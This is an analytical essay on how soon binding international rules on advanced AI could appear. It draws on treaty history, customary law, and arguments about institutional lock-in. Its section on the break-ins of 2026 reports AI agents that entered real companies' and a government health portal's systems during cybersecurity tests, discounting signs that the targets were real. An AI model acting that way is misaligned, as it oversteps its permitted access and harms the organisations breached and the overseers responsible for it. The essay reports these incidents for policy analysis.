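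The new mandate is slightly stronger than the old one because the group now has to write an instrument, not just elements of one. But a single government can still block it in 2028. The CCW has not agreed on new limits for any weapon since it tightened the rules on mines in May 1996, though members added a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003.

The consensus rule also removes the pressure that Mantilla found at the 1949 Geneva conference, because a state that can't be outvoted has less reason to compromise. Even in the General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution, isolation has not stopped the United States from voting no. It voted for the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons but against the 2025 one, joined only by Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The 2025 resolution was not binding, so losing the vote had little consequence for the United States.

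Supporters could still negotiate outside the CCW, as countries did on landmines in the Ottawa process, but some are reluctant. South Africa wants negotiations but warned in September against moving them out of the CCW, because splitting the discussion could deepen the divisions.

### Do armies make the rules while diplomats talk?

Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, argues that norms on autonomous weapons are forming through the way armies design, test and use the weapons. She and Hendrik Huelss make the argument in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018). They say most research on norms looks at those that governments discuss and write down, and misses the standards that develop as soldiers and engineers repeatedly do something and come to see it as normal. Nobody has to propose such a standard, and the public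 may never hear of it.

Bode's best evidence comes from air defence. Armies and navies have used systems such as the American Patriot for decades to shoot down missiles and aircraft. In their automatic modes, these systems can detect, track and fire at a target, while a person has a few seconds to approve or stop the attack. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Bode and Tom Watts studied 28 air defence systems and concluded that operators often lack the time or information to question what the machine recommends. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Governments continued to treat such supervision as adequate. If they now agree that humans must keep control of autonomous weapons, many will assume that their current practices are enough.

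The Geneva talks offer some support for this. India, Japan and Singapore wanted a definition that would leave out weapons already in service. The United States and India want future meetings to include exchanges about national practice, and the American delegation said these would directly inform the new instrument. What armies do in 2027 could therefore influence what the instrument allows in 2028. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026.

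But practice does not always turn into a norm. In the First World War the main armies used gas for more than three years, and governments still banned it in 1925. Practice alone is also not enough to create customary international law. A standard can spread among armies only if each knows what the others do. Human Rights Watch points to growing reports that autonomous weapons are already in use, but according to Swissinfo, neither the UN nor the ICRC could confirm a few months before the conference that anyone had used one. Bode's argument is strongest for air defence, where the practice is old and fairly well known, and more speculative for newer weapons such as armed drones.

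Her argument may apply even better to AI that recommends targets to people. Antena 3 reports that Israel and the United States have used AI targeting systems for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, and that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. If a person approves each strike, however briefly they review the recommendation, the system falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, so an agreement on autonomous weapons in 2028 would probably not cover it.

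Governments have barely started on rules for these other military uses. When Guterres asked for their views in 2025, only 31 replied, compared with 73 that replied about autonomous weapons the year before. That December the General Assembly voted 167 to five to hold three days of informal talks. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States, which had supported a similar resolution in 2024, now objected to "creating a global governance regime" that would centralise control of the technology.

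The four dates look quite different for general principles and for more specific norms. The entries on conduct are rough.

| Norm | First proposed | Formal rule | Change in conduct | Taken for granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI should be safe, transparent and accountable | Mid-2010s | Soft law from 2019 | Hard to measure | In official statements, since about 2021 |
| Developers should assess advanced models for severe risks | 2023, as an international demand | Company promises in 2024, EU law the same year | Since about 2023, at the leading companies | No |
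| Humans should keep control of autonomous weapons | 2012–13 | None | Armies are adding autonomy | In principle, but not what it requires |

The general principles needed little preparation because they committed nobody to much. Autonomous weapons have had long preparation, with 13 years of reports, drafts and campaigning, but no sudden formal adoption yet. Negotiators at a treaty conference in 2027 could build on that work, starting from an agreed description of the weapons and an agreed list of subjects, which is more than the landmine negotiators had in October 1996.

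### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' computers. Anthropic revealed four cases between 30 July and 9 September. Its Claude models were taking cybersecurity tests they had been told were simulations, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had discounted signs that the targets were real, but had not tried to hide what they did. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

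In the case with the clearest effect on a foreign government, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The government did not hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident completely unacceptable.

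These incidents look like warning shots. They confirmed researchers' long-standing prediction that a capable agent can do damage outside its test environment without anyone intending it. They also exposed a reporting gap like the one at Chernobyl, since Australia did not learn of the breach for about three months.

The European Commission has gone furthest in response. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. It may not have the power to do much, because the AI Act exempts some research. The Next Web reports that some lawyers think this exemption covers tests on models before their release, when most of these break-ins happened.

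Members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals on advanced AI, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Another, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for harm to outsiders that no one instructed the models to cause. None had become law by early December, and any that passes would need President Trump's signature.

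It is hard to tell how much of this the incidents caused. AI was already an issue in November's congressional elections, in which candidates also campaigned on jobs and electricity prices. The EU adopted the law behind its inquiries two years before the break-ins. Stronger evidence that the incidents acted as a warning shot would be a proposal that governments rejected before the summer of 2026 and accepted afterwards.

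So far, individual governments and the EU have responded separately. After Chernobyl, by contrast, experts had drafted two treaties within four months. The AI incidents meet two of the five conditions in The Option Space's study fairly well, since the causes are mostly known and the harm crossed borders. They meet the other three poorly. No international body has the authority to investigate an AI company, and the UN's new panel can only report on the science. The American government opposes global rules. Solutions exist mainly in the EU's code of practice and in bills that have not passed. The five conditions would therefore predict no quick treaty, and there has been none. This only weakly supports the conditions, because the harm was also small, and governments might have done little even if all five had been met.

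The November conference in Geneva on autonomous weapons was an early chance to see whether the break-ins had changed governments' minds about binding rules. Russia and the United States kept their positions from before the summer. This does not show that they would refuse rules on testing or on reporting incidents, because autonomous weapons are a different problem from agents that escape a test, and both governments had military reasons to resist.

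## How soon could binding international rules on advanced AI appear?

Going by past cases, a binding international rule on advanced AI within five years is possible but less likely than not. Governments have taken from three to 139 years to turn a proposal into a formal international rule, with a median of 25. "Binding" here means a legal duty specific to advanced AI that covers both the United States and China. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the Council of Europe's convention, which China has not signed, meets that definition.

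### How long past rules took

The table lists 17 rules with reasonably clear dates for both first proposal and formal adoption. The last column records whether a permanent body of governments already dealt with the subject when someone first proposed the rule. Many of the dates are rough. The proposal date for CFCs, for instance, is the year scientists warned about them.

| Rule | Proposed | Formal rule | Years | From rule to changed behaviour | Forum at the start |
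|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical staff are neutral | 1861 | 1864 | 3 | About 6 years | No |
| No anti-personnel mines | 1992 | 1997 | 5 | Behaviour changed first | Yes |
| Early warning of nuclear accidents | 1981 | 1986 | 5 | No clear date | Yes |
| Reactor safety | 1986 | 1994 | 8 | No clear date | Yes |
| No blinding lasers | 1986 | 1995 | 9 | No change needed | Yes |
| No conquest | 1918 | 1928 | 10 | About 17 years | No |
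| No spread of nuclear weapons | 1958 | 1968 | 10 | No clear date | Yes |
| Limits on CFCs | 1974 | 1987 | 13 | About 2 years | Yes |
| No bombardment of undefended towns | 1874 | 1899 | 25 | Broke down | No |
| No gas in war | 1899 | 1925 | 26 | Behaviour changed first | No |
| A code for armies on land | 1872 | 1899 | 27 | No clear date | No |
| No colonial rule | 1927 | 1960 | 33 | Behaviour changed first | No |
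| No cluster munitions | 1974 | 2008 | 34 | At once, among members | No |
| Minimum standards in civil wars | 1912 | 1949 | 37 | No clear date | No |
| Protection of civilians from attack | 1923 | 1977 | 54 | About 13 years | No |
| Votes for women | 1848 | 1952 | 104 | Behaviour changed first | No |
| No slave trading | 1787 | 1926 | 139 | Behaviour changed first | No |

Eight rules took 13 years or less, nine took 25 or more, and none fell in between, so the median of 25 years is not really a typical wait.

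Six of the rules had a forum from the start, and they took between 5 and 13 years, with a median of 8.5. Excluding them raises the overall median from 25 years to 33, while the range stays at 3 to 139. This looks like strong evidence that having a forum ready helps, but diplomacy may simply have become faster. All six proposals date from 1958 or later, and of the seven proposals since 1945, only the ban on cluster munitions lacked a forum. The result also depends on the definition used, since excluding the nine rules for which a standing body ran the final negotiations raises the median only from 25 years to 26.

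Seventeen cases is a small sample, and it isn't random. These rules are well known largely because governments eventually adopted them. Two nuclear proposals from 1946, one for international control of atomic energy and one for a ban on use that binds the nuclear powers, are still not in force 80 years later. The median is also sensitive to single cases. Excluding the 1960 resolution on colonial rule, which is debatable because it was not binding, cuts the median from 25 years to 19.

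The gap between a formal rule and a change in behaviour is harder to measure. It can be measured in only five cases, where it ranges from 0 to 17 years, with a median of 6. In five others, behaviour changed before the formal rule. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no clear date for a change in behaviour because its effect was to prevent countries from building weapons. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) cites President Kennedy's fear that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them.

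A signed treaty may also take years to come into force. *Accelerated Formation of Customary International Law* (Scharf, 2014) gives the dates for some large treaties. Governments negotiated the Law of the Sea Convention from 1973 to 1982, but it needed sixty ratifications and did not come into force until 1994. The statute of the International Criminal Court also needed sixty and got them in four years, but work on it had begun in 1949. The treaty on early notice of nuclear accidents came into force within about a month because it needed the consent of only three states. Negotiators of an AI treaty could also require the consent of only a few states.

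### Turning the record into a probability

In the simplest model, a rule is equally likely to appear in any year, however long people have been campaigning for it. If the average wait is m years, the chance of a rule within T years is 1 − e^(−T/m). With an average wait of 15 years, the chance within five years is 1 − e^(−5/15), or about 28 per cent.

Fifteen is illustrative, and the table would support other figures. The average wait across all 17 rules is 32 years, which gives 14 per cent. For the six rules that had a forum from the start, the average is a little over eight years, which gives 45 per cent. Advanced AI probably falls between the two, because the UN has a panel and a dialogue on AI but neither can make rules.

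In *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review of Matthijs Maas's book on AI governance, Chesterman (2026) argues that major change in the institutions of world order requires crisis. He points out that it took a world war to produce the League of Nations and another to produce the UN. The claim is too strong for narrower rules, since no shock determined the timing of the 1899 Hague conference or the landmine treaty. But assuming that binding AI rules would require a shock is useful for estimating how soon they could appear.

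Let λ be the number of shocks per year and p the chance that each one leads to a binding rule. Over T years, the expected number of shocks that lead to a rule is λpT, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λpT). If a shock comes every two years on average (λ = 0.5) and each has a one-in-five chance of leading to a rule (p = 0.2), then over five years λpT is 0.5 and the chance of at least one binding rule is about 39 per cent.

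That is higher than 28 per cent only because the assumed numbers, a shock every two years and a one-in-five chance of success each time, give an average wait of ten years rather than 15. The advantage of the shock model is that it separates what preparation can change from what it cannot.

| Chance of a rule within five years | p = 0.05 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shock every four years | 6% | 22% | 39% |
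| A shock every two years | 12% | 39% | 63% |
| A shock every year | 22% | 63% | 86% |

Preparation raises p. The experts who met after Chernobyl could write two treaties in four weeks because they had guidelines to work from. For AI, the equivalent would be an agreed definition of a serious incident, a draft requirement to report one, tested inspection methods and a body with authority to receive the reports. None of this affects λ, which depends on how capable the systems are, how carefully companies test and contain them, and luck. Better safety work should lower λ and so make a treaty less likely in the short run, but it is still worth doing because it prevents the same accidents the treaty is meant to prevent.

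The values of λ and p also depend on what counts as a shock. Counting every AI break-in disclosed in 2026 gives several shocks in one year and no binding global rule by December, so λ is high and p looks low. Counting only events on the scale of Chernobyl gives a much lower λ and probably a higher p. Either definition is reasonable if it is chosen in advance and used for both λ and p.

A more serious weakness is that the formula treats each shock as an independent attempt. Governments refused mandatory reactor standards after Chernobyl and again after Fukushima, for much the same reasons. If there is an even chance that some great power will block any rule for the whole five years, and p is otherwise 0.4, the average p is still 0.2, but the chance of a rule falls from 39 per cent to 32 per cent. Preparation can do little to overcome a government's objection to the aim of a rule.

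The chance that a rule is adopted also depends on what it requires. A duty to tell other governments about a serious AI incident would require little of governments until an incident happened, so its chance of adoption should be well above that of a limit on training new models.

### Consensus, breakaway or a deal between two powers

A treaty that every major state negotiates by consensus would have the widest reach but is probably the slowest route. Even for autonomous weapons, the experts will not decide until 2028 whether to recommend a binding instrument, and general-purpose AI has no comparable forum. When the UN discussed AI at its Summit of the Future in 2024, Chesterman writes, there was neither the will nor the money to create an ambitious new institution. A new body would also need time to acquire real powers. *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Maas, 2024) notes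 that the IAEA took about a decade to gain a leading role in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and that its verification powers grew significantly only in 1997, forty years after it opened.

Governments could instead extend existing treaties on aviation, shipping, telecommunications and road traffic. Maas doubts that this would be enough for general-purpose systems, since each treaty covers only its own field. Courts could reinterpret old rules to cover new technology, but this would be slow, and some interpretations would stretch the rules too far to be accepted. Maas gives the example of a lawyer who argues that a 1907 ban on bombing from balloons also prohibits weapons in orbit.

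A breakaway treaty could be much faster. The treaties on mines and cluster munitions each took less than a year and a half from the call for negotiations. But members of those treaties gave up weapons of their own, whereas most states that might sign an AI treaty have no advanced models to restrict. Without the United States and China, the treaty would work only if members controlled something developers needed, such as customers or computer chips. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", a proposal included in Hatz's review of work on the nuclear analogy, relies on such control. Members would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI and together restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. The plan would be hard to carry out without the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and China would have reason to see it as a way to lock in an American lead.

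A deal between the United States and China would need only two signatures. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that no broad agreement on military AI is possible unless these two countries agree first, but describe cooperation between the two so far as tentative and narrow. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty, but it shows that the two governments can agree about a specific danger that both want to avoid.

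The hotline and test ban that followed the Cuban missile crisis show how quickly rivals can reach agreements after a scare. Boudreaux and colleagues trace the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the superpowers' mutual vulnerability, but they expect no equivalent for AI until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, think mutual vulnerability could come from each side's ability to disable the other's AI projects through sabotage. If they are right, both the conditions for a deal and a dangerous crisis could appear quickly.

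A deal between two great powers would bind only those two states, but it could lead others to join. In a version of Granovetter's threshold model where one great power counts as much as many ordinary states, its decision to join can bring in states that were waiting for enough others to join. With both powers committed, the remaining governments would have little reason to hold out.

### Could customary law form faster?

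Customary law can form without a conference or ratification, but lawyers used to expect this to take decades. According to Scharf, French jurists generally looked for at least forty years of practice and German jurists for thirty. After the Second World War, some lawyers began to think customary law could form much faster.

On 28 September 1945 President Harry Truman proclaimed that the resources of the American continental shelf, the shallow seabed off the coast, belonged to the United States. Until then, coastal states had controlled only a narrow strip of sea. Companies were learning to drill offshore, and postwar demand for oil was rising. No government protested. Within five years half the world's coastal states had made similar claims, and commentators were describing the new rule as customary law that had formed almost instantly.

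The claim in the Truman Proclamation spread quickly because every coastal state that copied it gained some seabed. A limit on AI would require governments to give something up, so the proclamation is a poor guide to how soon one might form. It is more useful for estimating how quickly governments could claim new powers over AI, such as a right to inspect foreign models before allowing them onto the market.

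Outer space is a closer parallel, because only two countries were launching rockets and both accepted restraints. In 1963, after only a few dozen flights, the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of principles for space, including one that no state could own the Moon or other celestial bodies. Two years later the lawyer Bin Cheng asked whether such resolutions could create "instant" customary law. He argued that customary law consists entirely of states' belief that something is the law. If so, it needs no period of practice, and even a nonbinding resolution can be evidence of that belief.

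In *Some considerations regarding "'Instant' International Customary Law", fifty years later*, Mejía-Lemos (2015) points out that Cheng concluded the space resolutions were not law, although people often cite him as if he had found that they were. Cheng thought the rule against owning celestial bodies might become custom in time if UN members, including both superpowers, kept to it. Mejía-Lemos rejects Cheng's view that belief alone is enough to create custom, because it does not match how states and courts identify custom.

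The argument soon mattered less for space, because governments put the main principles into a treaty in 1967. *Space Law as Twenty First Century International Law* (2024) counts five space treaties within twelve years, negotiated by the United States and the Soviet Union in the middle of a race between them. (It has all five in force by then, but the last, on the Moon, took effect only in 1984.)

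The leading judgment on how quickly custom can form is the International Court of Justice's *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* (1969). Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed by equidistance, using a line whose every point is equally far from the two coasts. West Germany had not ratified the 1958 convention that contained this rule, but they argued that custom bound it anyway. The Court rejected the argument by 11 votes to 6, according to Refworld's *Analysis of North Sea Continental Shelf Cases*. It accepted that a new custom can form in a short time, but only if practice in that time is "both extensive and virtually uniform", including among the states most affected, and shows that governments think the law requires it. Too few states had used equidistance to meet this test. The Court did treat the basic right to a continental shelf as established custom, 24 years after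 Truman's proclamation.

Scharf explains the fast cases by arguing that fundamental change speeds up the formation of custom. He calls such periods "Grotian moments", a phrase Richard Falk coined after the jurist Hugo Grotius. His main example is the Nuremberg trials. Four states wrote the tribunal's charter, nineteen more joined it, and in December 1946 the General Assembly unanimously affirmed its principles. Courts later treated these principles as having become law almost at once. His other examples are the continental shelf, outer space and the Yugoslavia tribunal's rulings on civil wars. In *Will Climate Change Be the Next Grotian Moment?* (2024) he asks whether climate change could have the same effect.

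James Green, reviewing Scharf's book *Customary International Law in Times of Fundamental Change*, agrees that custom sometimes forms quickly but doubts that explaining this requires the new concept of a "Grotian moment". Lawyers have always weighed the length, consistency and spread of a practice against its circumstances, and fundamental change is one such circumstance. Green also reports that Scharf examined two cases that did not qualify as Grotian moments: armed intervention to protect foreign populations, and the wider right of self-defence that some governments claimed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Great upheaval is therefore not enough to produce a Grotian moment, and since lawyers recognise one only afterwards, the concept is little help in predicting the next.

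Other lawyers object to the idea of instant custom. Krivokapić, in *On the Issue of So-Called "Instant" Customs in International Law*, considers it contrary to the nature of custom. The International Law Commission also rejects it in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries*, saying that the period can be short but some time must pass. Scharf himself warns against relying on General Assembly resolutions alone, because the UN Charter gives them only the force of recommendations, they mix existing law with hopes for the future, and governments may vote for them to look good. Stephen Schwebel, a judge at the International Court of Justice, called this "fake consensus".

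These objections count heavily against a customary rule on AI forming quickly. The General Assembly adopted its 2024 resolutions without a vote, but they express aims rather than legal duties. Scharf accepts that a handful of objecting states can stop a rule from forming if they play an important part in the activity, and the United States now opposes global rules. Companies also carry out most of the relevant practice, and their conduct does not create custom. If the United States, China and the EU all began to require safety tests by law, and described this as an international duty, a rule could form within a few years, but by then they would probably find it easy to sign a treaty.

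### What could make AI faster or slower than past cases

Hatz's main finding is that nuclear history can help writers on AI even where it does not supply a template. Many proposals draw on nuclear institutions, especially the IAEA, but the 43 works she reviews also take from that history concepts such as deterrence, warnings about what failed, and evidence that governments once considered ideas as bold as international ownership of uranium. These other uses do not require AI to resemble nuclear weapons closely, but using nuclear history to predict a date for binding rules does. The same literature gives reasons to doubt that resemblance. AI is mostly software, private companies lead its development, it changes faster, and governments do not agree about its dangers as they did about the bomb after Hiroshima.

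Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concludes that the right model for governing it depends on how it develops. International control like that of nuclear materials would suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can track. If powerful AI becomes cheap, a better comparison is genetic engineering, whose governance relies much more on shared norms among researchers.

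The small number of developers should make binding rules possible sooner. Kerry and colleagues note that, at least until the end of 2024, only a few countries and large companies had the money and data to build the most advanced models. A rule on the most capable AI could therefore start with two governments and perhaps ten companies, whereas landmine negotiations had to cover dozens of armies and producers. This advantage will shrink if others learn to build comparable systems cheaply.

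Private companies decide what AI to build, which safeguards to use and when to release it, which makes it less clear who can deliver on a promise. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members promised to keep their own laws on digital technology consistent with international law but only "called on" companies to respect human rights. Chesterman criticises Maas for writing in his book about what "we" should do when the people with power over AI have different interests. Maas is more hopeful about a patchwork of overlapping institutions, which can experiment and learn from one another.

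Chesterman may overstate how much the companies' power slows a treaty, because governments have regulated private industries by treaty before, as they did with the makers of CFCs. American limits on chip exports have also restricted who can train advanced models, as he acknowledges. But policy can reverse quickly. The Biden administration introduced export controls on some models in January 2025, and the Trump administration declined to enforce them. By mid-2026, worries about cyberattacks had led the Trump administration to arrange government checks on advanced models before release, but these were voluntary.

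The most common technical objection to binding rules is that compliance would be hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but a model is a file that anyone with access can copy, and the same model can write software or plan an attack. Mauricio Baker, in a study that Hatz covers, thinks verification could become as manageable as it was in nuclear arms control if inspectors focused on chips and developed their methods in advance. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe what this might involve: a global register of chips, licences that chips need in order to keep running, and built-in limits on their computation. They favour pausing AI development and are optimistic about the politics, but they admit that some of the hardware is not ready. Chips are also harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive,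 and tracking them does nothing about a model that someone has already released.

Verification has not always delayed treaties. The landmine negotiators accepted members' own reports and finished on time. But a government that stops making mines loses little if a distant country cheats, while one that pauses its most advanced AI could fall behind if its main rival cheats. Verification therefore matters much more for a limit on capabilities than for a duty to report accidents.

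Rivals can still reach agreement, as the space treaties show. But the superpowers gave up little in space that either could have used soon, and neither had to trust the other's laboratories. Conditions may be less favourable for AI safety. Jeffrey Ding, whose study of nuclear safety cooperation is also in Hatz's review, found that more complex technologies required more trust between the two sides, because sharing them could reveal secrets. Eoghan Stafford and colleagues modelled technology races and found that they were especially dangerous when competitors were closely matched, which is a concern if the leading American and Chinese developers are.

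As AI systems become more capable, they can cause larger accidents, which raises λ, and governments may become convinced that the danger is real. But rapid progress also gives negotiators less time before the technology changes. For example, a limit on the computation used to train a model weakens as developers learn to get the same ability from less computation. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts should revise the limit regularly. Without such a provision, a treaty that took 13 years, the longest wait for any rule in the table with a forum from the start, would regulate models that developers had stopped building a decade earlier.

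## Do rules set early become hard to change later?

An AI treaty can also come too early, if governments write it before they understand the technology and then cannot change it. William MacAskill thinks many institutions go through "early plasticity, later rigidity". In *What We Owe the Future*, he compares history to molten glass, which people can shape only until it cools. In the extreme case, called lock-in, rules or values become very hard to change.

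### The US Constitution

MacAskill's example is the US Constitution, which was written in 116 days and amended eleven times in its first six years, but only once in the last fifty.

According to the National Archives' *Constitution of the United States (1787)*, enough delegates had arrived to start work on 25 May 1787, and they signed the text on 17 September. According to the annotated copy from the U.S. House of Representatives, enough states had ratified the eleventh amendment by 7 February 1795, just under six years after the new government began work.

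The states ratified the first ten amendments to the US Constitution as a single package in December 1791. The only amendment of the last fifty years, ratified in 1992, restricts when members of Congress can raise their own pay. DocsTeach's *The Twenty-Seventh Amendment, as Included in the Original Bill of Rights* traces it to the proposals that Congress sent to the states in 1789.

| Period | Amendments ratified |
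|---|---|
| 1789–1795 | 11 |
| 1796–1864 | 1 |
| 1865–1870 | 3 |
| 1871–1912 | 0 |
| 1913–1971 | 11 |
| 1972–2026 | 1 |

The history of amendments to the US Constitution looks more like punctuated equilibrium, in which bursts of change interrupt long stable periods, than like gradual hardening. Americans added eleven amendments in the first six years, then only one in the 65 years to 1860. An observer in 1860 might well have concluded that the Constitution was locked in, but three amendments followed soon after the Civil War and another eleven between 1913 and 1971.

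Amending the US Constitution takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so 13 of today's 50 states can block an amendment. These fractions have not changed since 1789, so they can't by themselves explain why amendments nearly stopped after 1971. The historian Jill Lepore links the slowdown to political polarisation. In *Constitution was made to be amended. So what's stopping us?* (2026), she writes that members of Congress all but gave up proposing amendments after about 1968. People who wanted constitutional change fought instead over who sat on the Supreme Court and how the judges read the text, and the Constitution's legal meaning has changed since then even though its wording barely has.

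American states often amend their constitutions. Lepore counts more than 10,000 amendments formally proposed in the states, of which nearly 7,000 passed, compared with 27 of some 12,000 proposed in Congress. Several of those state constitutions are well over a century old, so age alone does not make a rule hard to change.

### The veto in the UN Security Council

The Security Council veto has changed much less. The UN Charter gives permanent seats to Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States, and any of them can block a decision. Many smaller states objected to this in 1945. Truthdig's *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter* (2026) argues that they signed in return for a promise of a review conference within ten years, and that the UN never held one.

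*Chapter XVIII* of the United Nations Charter provides for less than that. If no conference had met by the General Assembly's tenth session, members would vote on whether to hold one. Approval required a simple majority of the Assembly and the votes of any seven members of the Security Council. In 1955 the Assembly agreed in principle to hold a conference at a suitable time, but the conference has never met.

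Even a conference could not abolish the veto by itself, because all five permanent members have to ratify any amendment. The United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* lists the few amendments that have succeeded. They enlarged the Security Council from 11 to 15 members, enlarged the Economic and Social Council twice, and adjusted the voting rules to match, but did not change the veto.

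The amendment threshold protects the veto because the states that hold it would have to vote to give it up. Expectations also protect the veto, since the great powers joined the UN knowing that the organization could not take military action against them. The states that dislike the present Council also disagree about how to change it. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan want permanent seats, while a group led by Italy and Pakistan opposes any new ones, according to Geo News' *'Institutional paralysis': Pakistan urges abolition or curbs on UNSC veto power* (2026).

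Governments have made small changes to how the veto works without amending the UN Charter. The Security Council has long allowed decisions to pass when a permanent member abstains, although the Charter requires the "concurring votes" of all five. Since April 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of every veto, and it had held 21 of these meetings by October 2026. These meetings can't overturn a veto, though they may make it more embarrassing.

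The veto fits only half of MacAskill's pattern. It became rigid, but most states never had a chance to shape it, because the great powers had agreed on the voting formula at Yalta two months before the founding conference opened. If international rules on AI develop the same way, only the governments whose companies build the most advanced systems will have much influence early on.

### How AI could prolong a hold on power

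MacAskill expects a stronger kind of lock-in mainly because of advanced AI. In the past, change came when rulers died and their successors wanted different things, or when rival societies overtook their own. In *Will MacAskill*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argues that AI could remove both causes. Digital rulers would not age, and if they controlled the whole world they would have no competitors. He put the chance of such control emerging this century at about 10 per cent.

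In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) replies that something can live forever and still change its values. He observes that companies, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, but their values still shift. Lasting lock-in would need a single power that took over the world and kept its goals fixed. Hanson doubts that AI will improve suddenly enough to give one system that much of a lead.

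MacAskill has since argued that a ruler could end up with permanent control without having it at the start. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, he imagines a world government that can keep itself in power for ten years. In that time it finds a way to stay for another 20 years, and in those 20 a way to stay for another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Nobody has to plan for permanent rule, and the point of no return may come long before anyone has the means to rule forever.

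A government's chance of lasting 1,000 years depends heavily on the periods getting longer. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period, the first period lasts ten years, and each later one is twice as long as the one before. Seven periods add up to 1,270 years, and the chance of surviving all seven is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent. If every period lasted ten years, the government would have to survive 100 of them to reach 1,000 years, and its chance would be about one in 38,000. So the argument works only if rulers can keep making themselves safer. AI could help them do that by replacing soldiers and officials who might refuse orders.

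Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects to earlier steps in MacAskill's argument. He says that MacAskill offers no measure of how plastic a society is, and in places describes today's world as unusually homogeneous, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that its values are still open. MacAskill compares the present to the Hundred Schools of Thought in ancient China, when many philosophies competed. Schliesser notes that this era is also called the Warring States period, and suggests that ideas flourished partly because no empire existed to suppress them. He therefore thinks that anyone worried about lock-in should ask which institutions prevent empire, a question he believes MacAskill neglects. He also denies that technology has to narrow the range of values, since writing preserved old ideas but also allowed a great many new ones.

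Schliesser also criticizes a paper that MacAskill cites on how AI could make an institution last for millions of years. The paper assumes that most of the world's major powers would agree to create the institution, which Schliesser considers close to assuming world peace. His objection is strong against lock-in by agreement but weaker against lock-in by conquest, which MacAskill thinks may be more likely.

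Schliesser also accuses MacAskill and his movement of acting as humanity's legislators without anyone's consent. The same complaint applies to most early rules. Nearly three-quarters of the UN's 193 members, for example, joined after 1945 and had no say in creating the veto.

MacAskill wants many values to keep competing, rather than to lock in his own. But he thinks this requires governments to lock in some institutions first, which he calls the "lock-in paradox". Hanson replies that a body strong enough to limit competition between values could also end it.

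### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a new technology is easy to regulate at first because few people depend on it, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission on motor cars in the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

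The case for acting early is that governments and companies find it easiest to give up things they have not yet invested in, as armies did with blinding lasers. Many international rules have also taken decades to negotiate, so if governments wait until they understand advanced AI, their rules may come too late to affect it.

But people who write rules early make mistakes, such as the gap in the 1899 promise on poison gas that German officials exploited in 1915. Early rules can also lock in the positions states happen to hold at the time. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty still recognises only the five nuclear powers of 1968, although other countries have built nuclear weapons since.

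Collingridge recommended that decision-makers expect to be wrong, look for signs of error and make choices that are easy to correct.

### Provisional rules

MacAskill proposes something similar for AI in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*. The leading country could pause its most advanced AI development for a month, then use better information and advice from more capable AI to decide whether to extend the pause. Once AI reached human level, a month-long global convention could write a constitution that lasted only a year. Governments might agree to such short commitments even if they would never agree to ones lasting decades.

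Readers of the essay raised two problems. People who would accept a short pause may oppose it if its supporters openly hope to extend it. And a series of temporary constitutions, each longer than the last, could itself be a gradual form of lock-in.

How long an early rule lasts also depends heavily on what happens if governments do nothing when the review date arrives. The US Constitution originally stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and Article V prevented amendments to that clause until then. The protection expired automatically, and Congress banned slave imports from the first day it could. Under Article V, a state also cannot lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. That protection has no end date and is still in force. Unlike the 1808 clause, the UN's review clause left the veto in place unless governments acted.

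A review can also make a temporary rule permanent, as happened with the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995. Automatic expiry has its own risks. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed only one extension and expired in February 2026. If a limit on dangerous AI had to be renewed by consensus, one government could end it by refusing to renew it.

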